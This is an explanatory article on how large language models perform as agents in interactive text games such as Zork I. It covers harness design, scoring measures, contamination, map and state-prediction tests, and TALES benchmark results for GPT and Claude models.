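# How well large language models play interactive text games, and what the results show about them as agents

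## What a text game is and how a language model plays one

A text game, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game that describes its world in words. The player reads a description, types a short command such as "open window" or picks one from a list, and then reads what happened. The genre dates from the 1970s. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017), a paper about an early game-playing program, reports that it stayed popular until the late 1980s, when games with graphics became available. Writers still make new text games and enter them in yearly competitions.

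Since 2023, researchers have had large language models play these games. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from enormous amounts of writing to produce plausible text. Text games are played entirely in text, so such a model can play without seeing a screen. The games are useful for research because of their length. A long game takes hundreds of commands, whereas an exam question takes one reply. Most of those commands bring no sign of whether they helped, and the player has to explore, remember and plan along the way. Researchers call a model an agent when it works like this, choosing actions, seeing the results and continuing toward a goal.

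### The first steps of Zork I

The most famous text game is *Zork I*, which the company Infocom released in 1980. The player searches an underground empire for treasure and can earn up to 350 points. Play begins in an open field west of a white house. Boards cover the front door, and there is a small mailbox. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, printed a record of one program's play with the points that each command earned. It opens like this:

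| Step | Command | The game's reply, shortened | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open mailbox | There is a leaflet inside | 0 |
| 2 | take leaflet | Taken | 0 |
| 3 | south | South side of the house, boards over every window | 0 |
| 4 | east | Behind the house, a small window slightly ajar | 0 |
| 5 | open window | The window opens far enough to let someone in | 0 |
| 6 | west | The kitchen, with a sack and a bottle on the table | 10 |

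The leaflet is a welcome message, and the way into the house is at the back. With five more commands, the player pushes aside a rug in the living room, opens the trap door under it, picks up a sword and a lantern, and goes down into a dark cellar, which earns another 25 points. The trap door then crashes shut, and the player hears someone bar it.

### How a model takes a turn

A second program, the harness, connects the language model to the game. The game prints some text, which researchers call the observation. The harness adds the observation to a history of the session and sends that history to the model, which writes a command. The harness passes the command to the game's parser, which turns the words into an action or rejects them. The game then prints a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Each command and the game's reply to it make up one step.

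Harnesses differ in what they ask the model to write, what goal they set and what tools they supply. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a test on 25 Infocom games, asked the model for brief reasoning with each command. It kept both in the history but discarded any longer thinking that the model had produced first. It told the model to finish the game. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 games, asked for a single short phrase. It told the model to finish with the highest score and added that typing "help" might get it unstuck. Neither harness supplied maps or a notepad. Other harnesses do, and such tools can change a score considerably.

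The history grows with every step. In the runs by Phan and colleagues, it could pass 100,000 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. A harness for a longer session may therefore use compaction, replacing the older parts of the history with a summary, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

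When a game rejects a command, the error message typically shows whether the parser failed to recognize the words or recognized them but the action was impossible, as Cui and colleagues explain. The player should rephrase a command that wasn't recognized, but rephrasing won't help with an impossible action, which may require something else first, such as finding a key. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) counts working out what the parser will accept among the biggest challenges of the genre. Nearly every game accepts "take" and "go", but only some accept "tickle", "dig" or "bribe".

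### The game as a decision problem

Researchers describe this kind of task as a partially observable Markov decision process. What happens next depends only on the present situation and the player's command ("Markov"), and the player never sees the whole situation ("partially observable"). Côté and colleagues write a text game as a list of seven parts, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ), and the opening of Zork has an example of each.

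S is the set of states, each of which holds everything the game tracks, such as where the player is, the leaflet in the closed mailbox, and the lantern the player has not yet found. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the command. In most text games, a command in a given state has only one possible outcome, but Hausknecht and colleagues name Zork I as one of the exceptions, so the same command can turn out differently in two sessions. A is the set of words from which the player builds commands. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O determines which of them the player reads.

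Much of the difficulty arises because an observation in Ω does not always identify the state in S. In the record of play above, the game describes the field west of the house in exactly the same words before the player opens the mailbox and after the player has taken the leaflet, although the state has changed. To know which state the game is in, the player must remember what happened or use a command to check the inventory, the list of things the player carries.

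R is the reward, which here is zero points for each of the first five commands and 10 for the sixth. The player tries to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9 and the first command at t = 0, the 10 points for the kitchen are worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, at the start of the game. Programs that learn by trial and error use this discounted sum in training, but people who test language models usually just count the points.

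### How many commands there are

A player in Zork's opening field has only four commands that change anything: opening the mailbox, or walking north, south or west. Finding them blind would be hopeless. Hausknecht and colleagues worked out the size of the search for a program that forms four-word commands from a modest vocabulary of 700 words:

700⁴ = 240,100,000,000

They suggest that perhaps 100 million of those 240 billion word strings are grammatical commands that a parser could read, and that perhaps a hundred would have any effect in a given situation.

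Templates, which are commands with blanks in them such as "take ___ from ___", reduce the number of possible commands. A typical game has about 200 templates, with at most two blanks each, and a vocabulary of 700 words. That gives 200 × 700² = 98 million commands, about 2,450 times fewer than without templates. Zork I has 237 templates and 697 words, which gives 237 × 697² ≈ 115 million.

That is still far too many to try one by one. People can narrow the choices because they know what objects like mailboxes are for. The programs of 2019 lacked this knowledge and, according to the same paper, had no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it. A language model has been trained on text about many such objects, which is its most obvious advantage in these games.

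### Rare points, hidden maps and silent mistakes

Sensible commands aren't enough to finish a game, partly because points are rare. The solution to *Zork I* that Hausknecht and colleagues used takes 400 steps, with a reward about every nine steps. In *Zork III* the average gap is 39 steps. The short game *9:05* takes 22 steps and gives a single point at the end. These figures are for a player who makes no mistakes, and anyone else can go much longer without learning whether their recent commands achieved anything.

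The player also has to build a map. Going north and then south does not always lead back to the same place, and some passages, like Zork's trap door, work in only one direction. Mazes add rooms with nearly identical descriptions. An object's purpose may become clear only long after the player finds it. In *Infidel*, another Infocom game, the player can pick up some clusters of gems early on and needs them near the end to unlock a treasure chest. Zork I limits how much the player can carry, so the player has to choose what to leave behind before knowing what each object is for.

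Worst of all, some mistakes make a game unwinnable without ending it. *Wishbringer* gives the player a limited time at the start to deliver a note, and whatever the player has failed to collect by then is out of reach afterwards. The game author Andrew Plotkin devised a scale for this kind of trap. In a "merciful" game the player cannot die or get stuck. A "nasty" game can become unwinnable without warning but gives some sign of it afterwards, and a "cruel" one gives no sign at all. Côté and colleagues applied the scale to 50 games and rated 11 of them cruel, including all three Zorks, and six nasty. (The scale measures traps rather than puzzles: *Detective*, one of the easiest games in the set, also counts as cruel.)

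Human players save often so they can go back if they make a mistake. Phan and colleagues used a harness that saves the game after every command and lets the model return to any earlier step. The model still has to realise that something has gone wrong and work out roughly when it happened.

### TextWorld, Jericho and the programs before language models

Researchers can still run Infocom's games from the 1980s because the company wrote them for a virtual machine called the Z-machine. The Z-machine is a specification that an interpreter program can implement on any computer, so the same game file works everywhere (Microsoft, 2025). Two pieces of research software turned such games, and new ones like them, into test environments.

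TextWorld, from 2018, generates new games. A researcher sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest, and the software builds a world to match. It can build a quest backwards from the goal. For a quest about eating an apple, it starts with the apple in the player's hands, puts the apple in a fridge and closes the fridge. The game then opens from that position, and a solution is guaranteed because the player can reverse those steps. Because TextWorld keeps a full record of the game's state, it can also work out after every command whether the player has moved closer to the goal or further away.

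Jericho, from 2019, connects programs to games written for human players, such as Zork I. It reads the score and offers optional aids: saving and loading, random events that come out the same each time, the game's command templates and vocabulary, and a list of the commands that would currently have an effect. To make that list, Jericho saves the game, tries out templates filled with the names of nearby objects, notes which ones change the game world, and reloads after each. Hausknecht and colleagues call these aids handicaps and ask researchers to report which ones they use. Researchers still use both TextWorld and Jericho. Phan and colleagues ran their Infocom games through Jericho. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tests a method for making models explore more, uses the TALES suite, which includes both environments. In that suite, a solution takes about 14 steps on average in TextWorld games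 and 87 in Jericho games.

Several kinds of program played these games before large language models did. Golovin, from 2017, took its commands from published solutions and tutorials, and had separate routines for fighting, exploring and managing the inventory. Hausknecht and colleagues compared four others on Jericho games. One chose at random from a short list of common commands. NAIL followed hand-written rules and got a single attempt at each game. TDQN and DRRN used reinforcement learning, playing each game repeatedly and adjusting their choices based on the points they scored. TDQN built its commands from templates, while DRRN picked from Jericho's list of commands that work.

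| Program | Zork I, points out of 350 | Average share of points across games |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1.8% |
| NAIL | 10.3 | 4.9% |
| TDQN | 9.9 | 6.1% |
| DRRN | 32.6 | 10.7% |

In Zork, a player has 10 points on entering the kitchen and 35 on reaching the cellar. DRRN trained for about 1.6 million steps on each game, and its average Zork score was roughly that of a player who has just reached the cellar. Later programs of the same type did only slightly better. The best one compared in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) scored 38.8.

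These results are hard to compare fairly with those of language models. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) points out that the trained programs choose from candidate commands supplied by the game engine, while language models usually have to write their own, which is harder and closer to what people do. But language models also have an advantage, because their training data includes much of what people have written about Zork.

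### What counts as playing well

The oldest measure is the game score, the points that the game itself awards. It is easy to collect and allows comparison with older programs, but game designers awarded points to entertain people, not to measure them. A player can score highly in *Zork III* without winning, and can reach an ending in *Moonmist* or *The Witness* without the maximum score. The original *Adventure* gives every player 36 points at the start, so all four programs compared by Hausknecht and colleagues, including the random one, scored 36 out of 350. Some games have no points, only a win or a loss.

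Phan and colleagues proposed game progress as a replacement. It is the highest share of labelled checkpoints on the way to the ending that the player reaches at any point in the game. This follows the main story much more closely, but it depends on someone's judgement about which events are necessary. Because it records the highest share, a player who gets halfway and then makes the game impossible to finish keeps the 50 percent, so that score does not mean the player could have gone on to finish.

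Completion measures whether the player reached the ending. It is the hardest measure to dispute but the least informative about failure. None of the four programs scored the one point in *9:05*, and that zero doesn't show whether a program never left the bedroom or nearly finished. Successes can also be recorded wrongly. In the experiments for *ReflAct* (2025), the scoring of Jericho tasks sometimes counted a run as successful although the agent had died, and the researchers had to tighten the rule. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* calls the percentages in the table above "completion rates", but they are shares of the maximum game score, and a player can collect a tenth of the points in every game without finishing any.

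### Contamination and the missing human player

Contamination means that a game's text or solution was in the data a model learned from. It is almost certain for Zork, which fans have written about for over four decades. Microsoft released the source code of the three Zorks under an open licence in November 2025, and PC Gamer pointed out that anonymous copies had already been on the code-sharing site GitHub for several years.

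A language model may have seen text about a game in training and still be unable to use it to play. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Zork I in 2023, it described the game and its treasure hunt, but when asked for a full solution it made one up, wrongly placing a brass lantern in the mailbox. Contamination of this sort gives a player a general idea of what to expect and a few false leads. A newer model may remember much more, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much of its play is recall.

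A model that does well on a famous game may be reciting from its training data, so good results on these games are weaker evidence than bad ones. Cui and colleagues found that no model could complete their whole set of games, and they read this as failure despite a head start. Freshly generated or unpublished games avoid the problem. Ordinary knowledge of the world does not count as contamination. Knowing the *Odyssey* helps when facing the Cyclops in Zork I, but a human player may know it too.

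A human baseline is the result of people playing under conditions close to the model's. Without one, readers can't tell whether a score of 40 percent is poor or excellent. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines across AI testing need more rigour and openness about method before comparisons between people and models mean much. Research on text games has often lacked a human baseline. Tsai and colleagues state that the best programs of their time fell far behind human players, but they measured no players. Phan and colleagues note that Infocom's games can take people more than 30 hours, which gives a sense of scale but no score to compare with a model's.

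Test conditions matter because the limits are often tight. Cui and colleagues stopped every game after 100 steps. By then, even a player following a known solution to the Jericho games would have collected only 57 percent of the points. The fair comparison for a model under that rule is a person who has never seen the game, gets the same 100 commands, and has the same means of reviewing the game so far.

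## ChatGPT and GPT-4 on Zork, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 Tsai and colleagues tried it on Zork I. They gave it a correct solution to read and asked it about the game's map and goals, and they separately let it play. They do not state which version of ChatGPT they used. They mention GPT-4 but did not test it.

### Questions about the map

Tsai and colleagues gave ChatGPT a walkthrough, a list of commands that completes Zork, along with the game's reply to each command. They typed it into the chat one step at a time and asked ChatGPT to remember how the locations connect. They stopped after 70 steps and checked ChatGPT's answers against a map they drew from the same text.

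Mapping questions gave a starting place and one or two moves, and the answer was the place where the player would end up. Navigation questions gave two places, and the answer was the moves between them. Some questions used moves from the walkthrough, and others used those moves in reverse. For example, if the player goes north from the cellar to the troll room in the walkthrough, a reversed question might involve going south from the troll room.

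| Question | Moves in the walkthrough | Reversed moves | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, one move | 75.0% | 29.1% | 55.4% |
| Mapping, two moves | 50.0% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Navigation, one move | 65.6% | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Navigation, two moves | 38.7% | 3.8% | 22.8% |

ChatGPT did best when the answer was stated in the text. When a question involved two moves, it tended to lose track of the player's location. For example, a player who starts behind the house, enters it and walks west ends up in the living room, but ChatGPT started the westward move from the living room and ended up in a "trophy room". The route from the cellar to the gallery is south and then east, but ChatGPT proposed north and then east.

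The results for reversed moves are less certain than they look, because Zork has one-way passages and Tsai and colleagues don't describe checking whether every reversed move works in the game.

They also asked ChatGPT during the walkthrough what its next goal would be, and judged 17 of the 70 answers to be good. Early on, for instance, ChatGPT suggested finding a way into the white house. More often it named the next command, such as examining a sword in the room, instead of a purpose. Once, just after the player had climbed down from the canyon's rim to a ledge, it proposed climbing back up. The wording of the question may partly explain these answers. They asked for "the next goal" and for only one, and examining the sword is a reasonable answer to that.

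### ChatGPT's own game

A person copied the text between ChatGPT and the game. Each message to ChatGPT included Jericho's list of commands that would work, because without it ChatGPT often refused to suggest one. If ChatGPT suggested several, the person entered the first.

| Player | Zork I, points out of 350 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 |
| ChatGPT, reminded of its last command and its score | 15 |
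| ChatGPT with human guidance | 35 |
| ChatGPT with reminders and human guidance | 40 |
| NAIL (hand-written rules) | 10.3 |
| DRRN (trained on Zork) | 32.6 |
| RC-DQN (trained on Zork) | 34.0 |
| KG-A2C (trained on Zork) | 38.8 |

ChatGPT scored ten points, as many as a player gets for entering the kitchen. This put it level with NAIL and far behind the programs that had trained on Zork. Tsai and colleagues added the reminders because they noticed that ChatGPT often failed to keep track of what it had just done. They published one transcript for each way of playing, so the five-point gain may be luck.

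The scores of 35 and 40 come from games in which a person stepped in when ChatGPT stopped choosing moves. In one case, ChatGPT went up from the kitchen into a dark room, came back down, and then insisted that it had no valid move left. The person eventually pointed out that the list contained directions other than "up". This hinted at where to go as well as asking ChatGPT to continue, so the scores don't show that ChatGPT alone beat the trained programs. But the jump from 10 points to 35 suggests that much of the low score came from a chatbot's conversational habits, not only from weak play.

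### GPT-4 with a record of its moves

Lee (2024), in *A Study on the Evaluation of LLM's Gameplay Capabilities*, automated the exchange between model and game and ran 20 games of Zork I with each of three agents. The first used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the second used GPT-4 Turbo, and the third used GPT-4 Turbo with a persistent memory. This memory was a list of the moves so far, which the harness sent with every request. Each entry gave the place the player left, the direction, and the place the player reached.

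Lee gave the models a fixed list of verbs but did not tell them which commands would work at a given moment. Lee also told them to reply in no more than five words and to look around after an error message. A game ended if the player died, the model replied with something other than a command, or the player stayed in one place for 20 turns in a row.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with memory |
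|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 350 | 1.25 | 20.25 | 28.4 |
| Average number of moves | 63.2 | 130.1 | 193.5 |
| Share of the game's 110 places visited | 6.4% | 23.6% | 37.3% |
| Games that ended with the player stuck in one place | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Games that ended in death | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Games that ended with an unusable reply | 5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 never opened the kitchen window, so it never got into the house. Its few points came from an egg that counts as treasure. GPT-4 got inside and explored underground. With the memory, it also reached the gallery and took the treasure there, but it never learned that putting treasures in the trophy case earns more points.

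The 37.3 percent figure combines all 20 games. The agent reached 41 different places across them, and may have reached far fewer in a single game.

None of the agents solved any puzzle that blocks the way to a new place. For example, a player must drain the reservoir from elsewhere before crossing it, and must tie a rope to the railing to get down from the dome room. GPT-4 with memory reached the dome room, and "tie" was one of the permitted verbs, so a missing verb does not explain that failure. The list did leave out "push" and "press", which ruled out any puzzle that depends on a button. When stuck, the agents tended to repeat one command, or a cycle of four to six commands, until the 20-turn rule ended the game.

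It isn't clear how much the memory's design helped. Lee writes that ChatGPT handles each question and answer independently. If the harness worked that way too, plain GPT-4 chose every command with little or no record of the game so far. The extra eight points would then show the value of having any history at all, and a plain transcript might have helped as much as the list of moves.

### Finding routes on 53 maps

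A player can get stuck in Zork by losing track of the map or by failing to solve a puzzle, and the score doesn't show which happened. *MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested only how well models keep track of the map. It used the same two kinds of question as the 2023 study of ChatGPT, on a much larger scale. Several of the researchers had worked on both.

The test used 53 maps from the games in Jericho. For each map, the model read the opening of a walkthrough and then answered an average of about 245 questions on destinations and 184 on routes. A question was "easy" if the walkthrough contained every move it needed and "hard" if at least one was missing, usually the reverse of a move in the walkthrough. This time, people tried the missing moves in the real games and threw out the ones that failed.

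The prompt also gave the model more help by listing the legal moves and all the place names, and by asking it to write out every step of the path. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded on the questions both answered.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination, easy | 57% | 86% |
| Destination, hard | 32% | 59% |
| Route, easy | 15% | 58% |
| Route, hard | 3% | 48% |

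Of the other models, Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest to GPT-4, almost matching it on easy destinations but finding only 19 percent of the hard routes.

The destination scores are generous because an answer earned partial credit if its spelling resembled the right name. When Ding and colleagues required every step of the written path to be right, GPT-4's score on hard destinations fell to 35 percent. For routes, they executed the model's moves on the map and accepted any path that reached the destination.

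Student members of the team answered 61 of the questions. They got every destination right and, according to the detailed results, 82 percent of the routes, although the paper elsewhere describes the human answers as perfect. They did no worse on hard questions than on easy ones. But they averaged 15 minutes per destination and 30 minutes per route, and all of them needed notes, such as hand-drawn maps.

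The GPT models sometimes invented places or connections, and one such error was enough to make the rest of the answer wrong. Larger maps, longer paths and similar place names lowered GPT-4's scores. Longer room descriptions raised its scores, perhaps by making similar rooms easier to tell apart.

To see whether this matters in play, Ding and colleagues picked 284 moments in the walkthroughs where the best command is a movement. GPT-4 chose the right one about 52 percent of the time, and about 72 percent when the prompt also stated which directions led to which nearby places. GPT-4 could in principle have worked out that information from the text it had already read, so some of its bad moves came from not having a usable map.

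### Predicting what a command will do

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict how commands change objects in 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. They wrote each game state as a structured list of the objects, their properties and what each one contains. They gave GPT-4 the rules, the current state and a command, and asked it to produce the next state.

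One of their worked examples comes from a game about washing dishes. The player is holding a plate, a mug and a knife, all dirty, and the command is to put the plate in the mug. The rules allow "put" if the target is a container, the container is open, the player is holding the object and the object can be moved. The state lists the mug as an open container and the plate as movable, so the command works and two entries change:

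| | Contents before | Contents after |
|---|---|---|
| Player | plate, mug, knife | mug, knife |
| Mug | nothing | plate |

A complete prediction also has to show that the plate is still dirty, the score is still −1, and the dishwasher, the soap and everything else are unchanged. It has to follow the game's rules even where they contradict common sense, as they do here by letting a plate fit in a mug.

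Other changes happen without a command that names them. If the player turns on a sink, the direct effect is that the sink is on. But if a cup is standing in the sink, the game then fills the cup with water. Wang and colleagues tested the direct effects and these later effects separately, and then asked for both in a single prediction. With rules written by a person, and with GPT-4 writing out the full state, the accuracies were:

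| Prediction | When something changes | When nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the command | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Later effect, such as the cup filling | 38.6% | 73.8% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 63.5% |

The best of the other set-ups got only 49.7 percent of the later changes right. GPT-4 handled simple yes-or-no properties well. It erred mainly on properties that require arithmetic, such as a temperature that rises with each step, or knowledge of the world, such as a camera's aperture. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it often left out later changes that it got right when asked about them alone.

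It was much better at tracking the score and whether the game was over. It got these right 92.1 percent of the time with rules GPT-4 had written from the game's code, but only 61.5 percent with no rules.

Four of the researchers tried the prediction task on the five games on which GPT-4 did worst. They averaged 80 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4. Choosing the games this way probably exaggerates the gap between the researchers and GPT-4.

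### How small errors add up

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true state before every prediction. A simulator running on its own would have to build each prediction on the one before. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting n steps in a row right is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. With the 59.9 percent from the table above, ten steps give

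0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 percent. Far better accuracy still runs into trouble over a game as long as Zork I, with its 400-step solution.

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | All of 400 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 67.0% |

For an even chance of 400 correct steps in a row, a simulator could afford only about one error in every 580 steps.

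The assumption that errors are independent is only roughly true. If it held exactly, ChatGPT's accuracy on two-move routes in the 2023 map questions would be the square of its accuracy on single moves. For mapping questions that used moves from the walkthrough, single-move accuracy was 75 percent, which predicts 56 percent for two moves, and ChatGPT got 50. For navigation questions with reversed moves, single-move accuracy was 45 percent, which predicts 20 percent, and ChatGPT got 3.8. A two-move route is harder than two separate moves because the model also has to find the place in the middle. Errors can also cluster, which makes long runs of correct steps more likely than the formula predicts. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) may offer a mild example. It reports that a small model trained on mazes got 98.09 percent of single observations right and 86.9 percent of eight-step sequences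 entirely right, slightly above the 85.7 percent that independence implies.

The formula also treats every step as equally hard. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on checking and making plans in the same 31 games. They found that success depended mostly on a few key steps and that the total number of steps was a weaker guide to difficulty. If a game had 390 routine steps that a model never got wrong and ten hard ones that it got right 80 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect run would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Adding routine steps would not change that.

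Most importantly, a player can recover from mistakes more easily than a simulator can, because the real game replies after every command. A player who takes a wrong turn can read the new description and go back. For a player, pⁿ is a reasonable estimate only for mistakes that can't be undone, such as using up an object that a later puzzle requires.

### Did these models have a world model?

A world model here is an internal representation of how a world is laid out and behaves, which a player can use to predict what an action will do. Tsai and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had not learned one and was relying on superficial memorization, mainly because it did much worse on reversed moves.

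The results support a weaker claim, that ChatGPT could not reliably use what it had read. It answered 45 percent of the reversed one-move navigation questions correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from choosing at random among Zork's ten directions. GPT-4 later found 48 percent of the hard routes in the larger test. Neither model could have copied those answers from the walkthrough. But a model can reverse a single move without a map if it knows that south is the opposite of north. Longer hard routes are better evidence of a map, because the model has to join several moves in the right order.

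Questions of this kind also can't show what is happening inside a model, because a model might represent the map but fail to use it when answering. Ding and colleagues suggested looking for the maze's structure in the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done with a model trained on a board game, but left that for future work.

The 2023 set-up may have hidden some of what ChatGPT could do. The early steps may have dropped out of its context window before the questions came, though the researchers don't give the window's size. In the larger test, Meta's Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both had windows of 4,096 tokens, which had room for only 56 and 70 steps of a Zork walkthrough, respectively. ChatGPT's own comments after each step also took up space in the 2023 chat. In addition, the example questions the researchers printed didn't ask ChatGPT to work through the route before answering,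 whereas the people who took the later test needed notes and plenty of time.

The required answer format also affects the results. GPT-3.5 gave badly structured answers to about a quarter of the destination questions set by Ding and colleagues. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 either for the full state or for only what had changed. GPT-4's knowledge of the games was the same in both cases, but listing only the changes raised its accuracy from 63.5 to 73.9 percent when nothing changed and lowered it from 59.9 to 51.6 percent when something did. These figures are for both effects together, with rules written by a person.

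But format can't explain all of the failures. In the larger map test, GPT-4 missed about half of the hard routes even though the walkthrough fit in its context window, the prompt listed every place and move, and the model wrote out its path. Most likely, it had a partial grasp of these worlds that tended to fail when an answer depended on several steps.

### Later models

Few newer models have been given the same tests, and nobody seems to have published results for them on the 53 maps. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the state-prediction test on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Before training, it got 7 percent of the predictions right. They trained it first on answers from a larger model and then by rewarding correct predictions, and it reached 63 percent, against 65 percent for GPT-4 in 2024. The small model was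 better than GPT-4 when the game state stayed the same (84 percent against 74) but much worse when it changed (34 percent against 52). Unlike GPT-4, it had also trained on examples from the same collection of games, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about how much general-purpose models have improved.

Similar tests give a better idea of that progress. *GameTraversalBenchmark* (2024) reported that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was modestly better than GPT-4 Turbo at navigating two-dimensional game maps. *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025) found that GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 at writing small text games as working code.

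*From Word to World* (2025) reports the closest match to the state-prediction test. In a text world about science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, predicted the next state correctly 57 percent of the time, and 73 percent after seeing three examples. Open models trained on records of that world reached 98 percent. The games and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-4's 59.9 percent, but the newer general-purpose model still made many errors in a world it hadn't trained on. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, still cites the 2024 test as evidence that language models are unreliable simulators when they work from a prompt alone.

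## GPT-4-class models in computer-generated worlds and in games written for people

Researchers have also built text worlds that are much smaller and easier than Zork, in which players are told the goal and can reach it in a few dozen commands at most. Models of roughly GPT-4's ability did well in many of these worlds, and by early 2026 the best models had nearly mastered them. In games written for people, the same models still collected less than a fifth of the available points.

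The clearest evidence comes from TALES, Cui and colleagues' suite of 122 games, because every model plays both kinds of game with the same short prompt. The models type their own commands and get 100 steps per game.

### The five environments in TALES

| Environment | Games | One of its tasks | Average solution, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | Find the ingredients of a recipe and prepare them | 14 |
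| TextWorldExpress | 16 | Repeat a long list of commands in order | 33 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | Find an object in a room and look at it in the light | 6 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | Heat something, with a kitchen oven or a blast furnace | 42 |
| Jericho | 54 | Make an abandoned kingdom ready for its people's return | Often several hundred |

Software generates the games in the first four environments. The easiest TextWorld game has one room and one ingredient and takes seven commands. The hardest has 12 rooms and three ingredients and takes 44 commands. The player earns a point for each part of the task.

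TextWorldExpress is a much faster version of TextWorld with a stricter parser. Cui and colleagues added its list-repeating task, a form of the children's game Simon Says, as an entrance test. The player sees the whole list at the start and has to go back to the beginning after any mistake. The task requires no exploring or puzzle-solving, yet many models failed it. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.83 with progress in the other games. Cui and colleagues studied the play of only the nine models that did well on the hardest version of the test.

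ALFWorld simulates household chores. The player can hold one object at a time and scores one point for finishing the task. *tale suite trajectories downsampled*, a collection of TALES game records from 2026, includes the task in the table, which is set in a room with two beds, a desk and eleven drawers. Claude Sonnet 4 finished it in all five attempts, taking 14 to 17 steps each time. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a different set-up, finished it in one of five attempts, taking 50 steps.

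ScienceWorld covers elementary-school science. It has more rooms, more irrelevant objects and more complicated rules than ALFWorld. Some mistakes make a task impossible, but the player can restart at any time.

The Jericho games, which were written for people, have little in common with each other. The kingdom in the table comes from *DeepHome*, where the player has to restore essential systems, open gates and deal with threats, according to *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026). These instructions are far less specific than a recipe.

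### Scores by environment

The table below shows each model's average share of the available points over five attempts at every game. The first five results come from Microsoft's *tale suite*, the project's website, which lists results for 40 models. The other three come from the leaderboard in the 2026 collection.

| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
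| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 80.6% | 56.7% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 81.6% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 9.6% |
| o1 | 97.8% | 70.2% | 28.3% | 80.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 92.5% | 83.3% | 76.1% | 6.8% |
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 91.9% | 88.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 89.1% | 100% | 94.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 16.2% |

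GPT-4o is the closest of these models to the original GPT-4. The newest models triple its score on Jericho, but that score was so low that they still miss most of the points. On the generated games, the best models now score almost the same. The leaderboard includes no model from the second half of 2026, so the best score today may be higher than 17 percent.

A single overall score hides this split. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 60.4 percent when averaged over all 122 games, 54 of which are from Jericho. Averaging its scores for the five environments instead gives 81 percent.

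Extra thinking helped only a little in Jericho. OpenAI's o3 scored 14.2 percent at its low effort setting and 16.1 percent at its high one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.5 percent with thinking and 13.0 percent without. The harness may be partly responsible for the small gain, because it discarded the model's thinking after every step, so the model had to reconstruct its plan 100 times. Cui and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning at one step sometimes contradicted its reasoning at the next.

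### How much the step limit explains

Most Jericho games are too long to finish within the 100-step limit. Cui and colleagues report an average Jericho solution of 87 steps, but they apparently counted any solution longer than 100 steps as 100. Their own list of points by step includes 17 games with solutions of more than 300 steps, which alone would raise the average above 90.

The 100-step limit explains only part of the low scores. A player who follows known solutions gets 57 percent of the points within 100 steps, and GPT-5 got about 30 percent as many. In at least 19 of the 54 games, a known solution collects every point within the limit. A model that finished those 19 games and scored nothing in the others would average 35 percent, twice the best result on the leaderboard. The models therefore also did poorly in many of these short games.

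In Zork I, the known solution earns about 102 of the 350 points in the first 100 steps. The best models Cui and colleagues tested in 2025 got less than half of that, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mentioned Zork in its reasoning, a strong sign that it had seen the game in training. Some models spent a long time trying to open a door after finding another way around it. Others did not work out that they needed a lamp in the dark, or went back and forth between the same few places. Several tried to use objects they had seen earlier that were not in the current room.

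### Goals, error messages and commands

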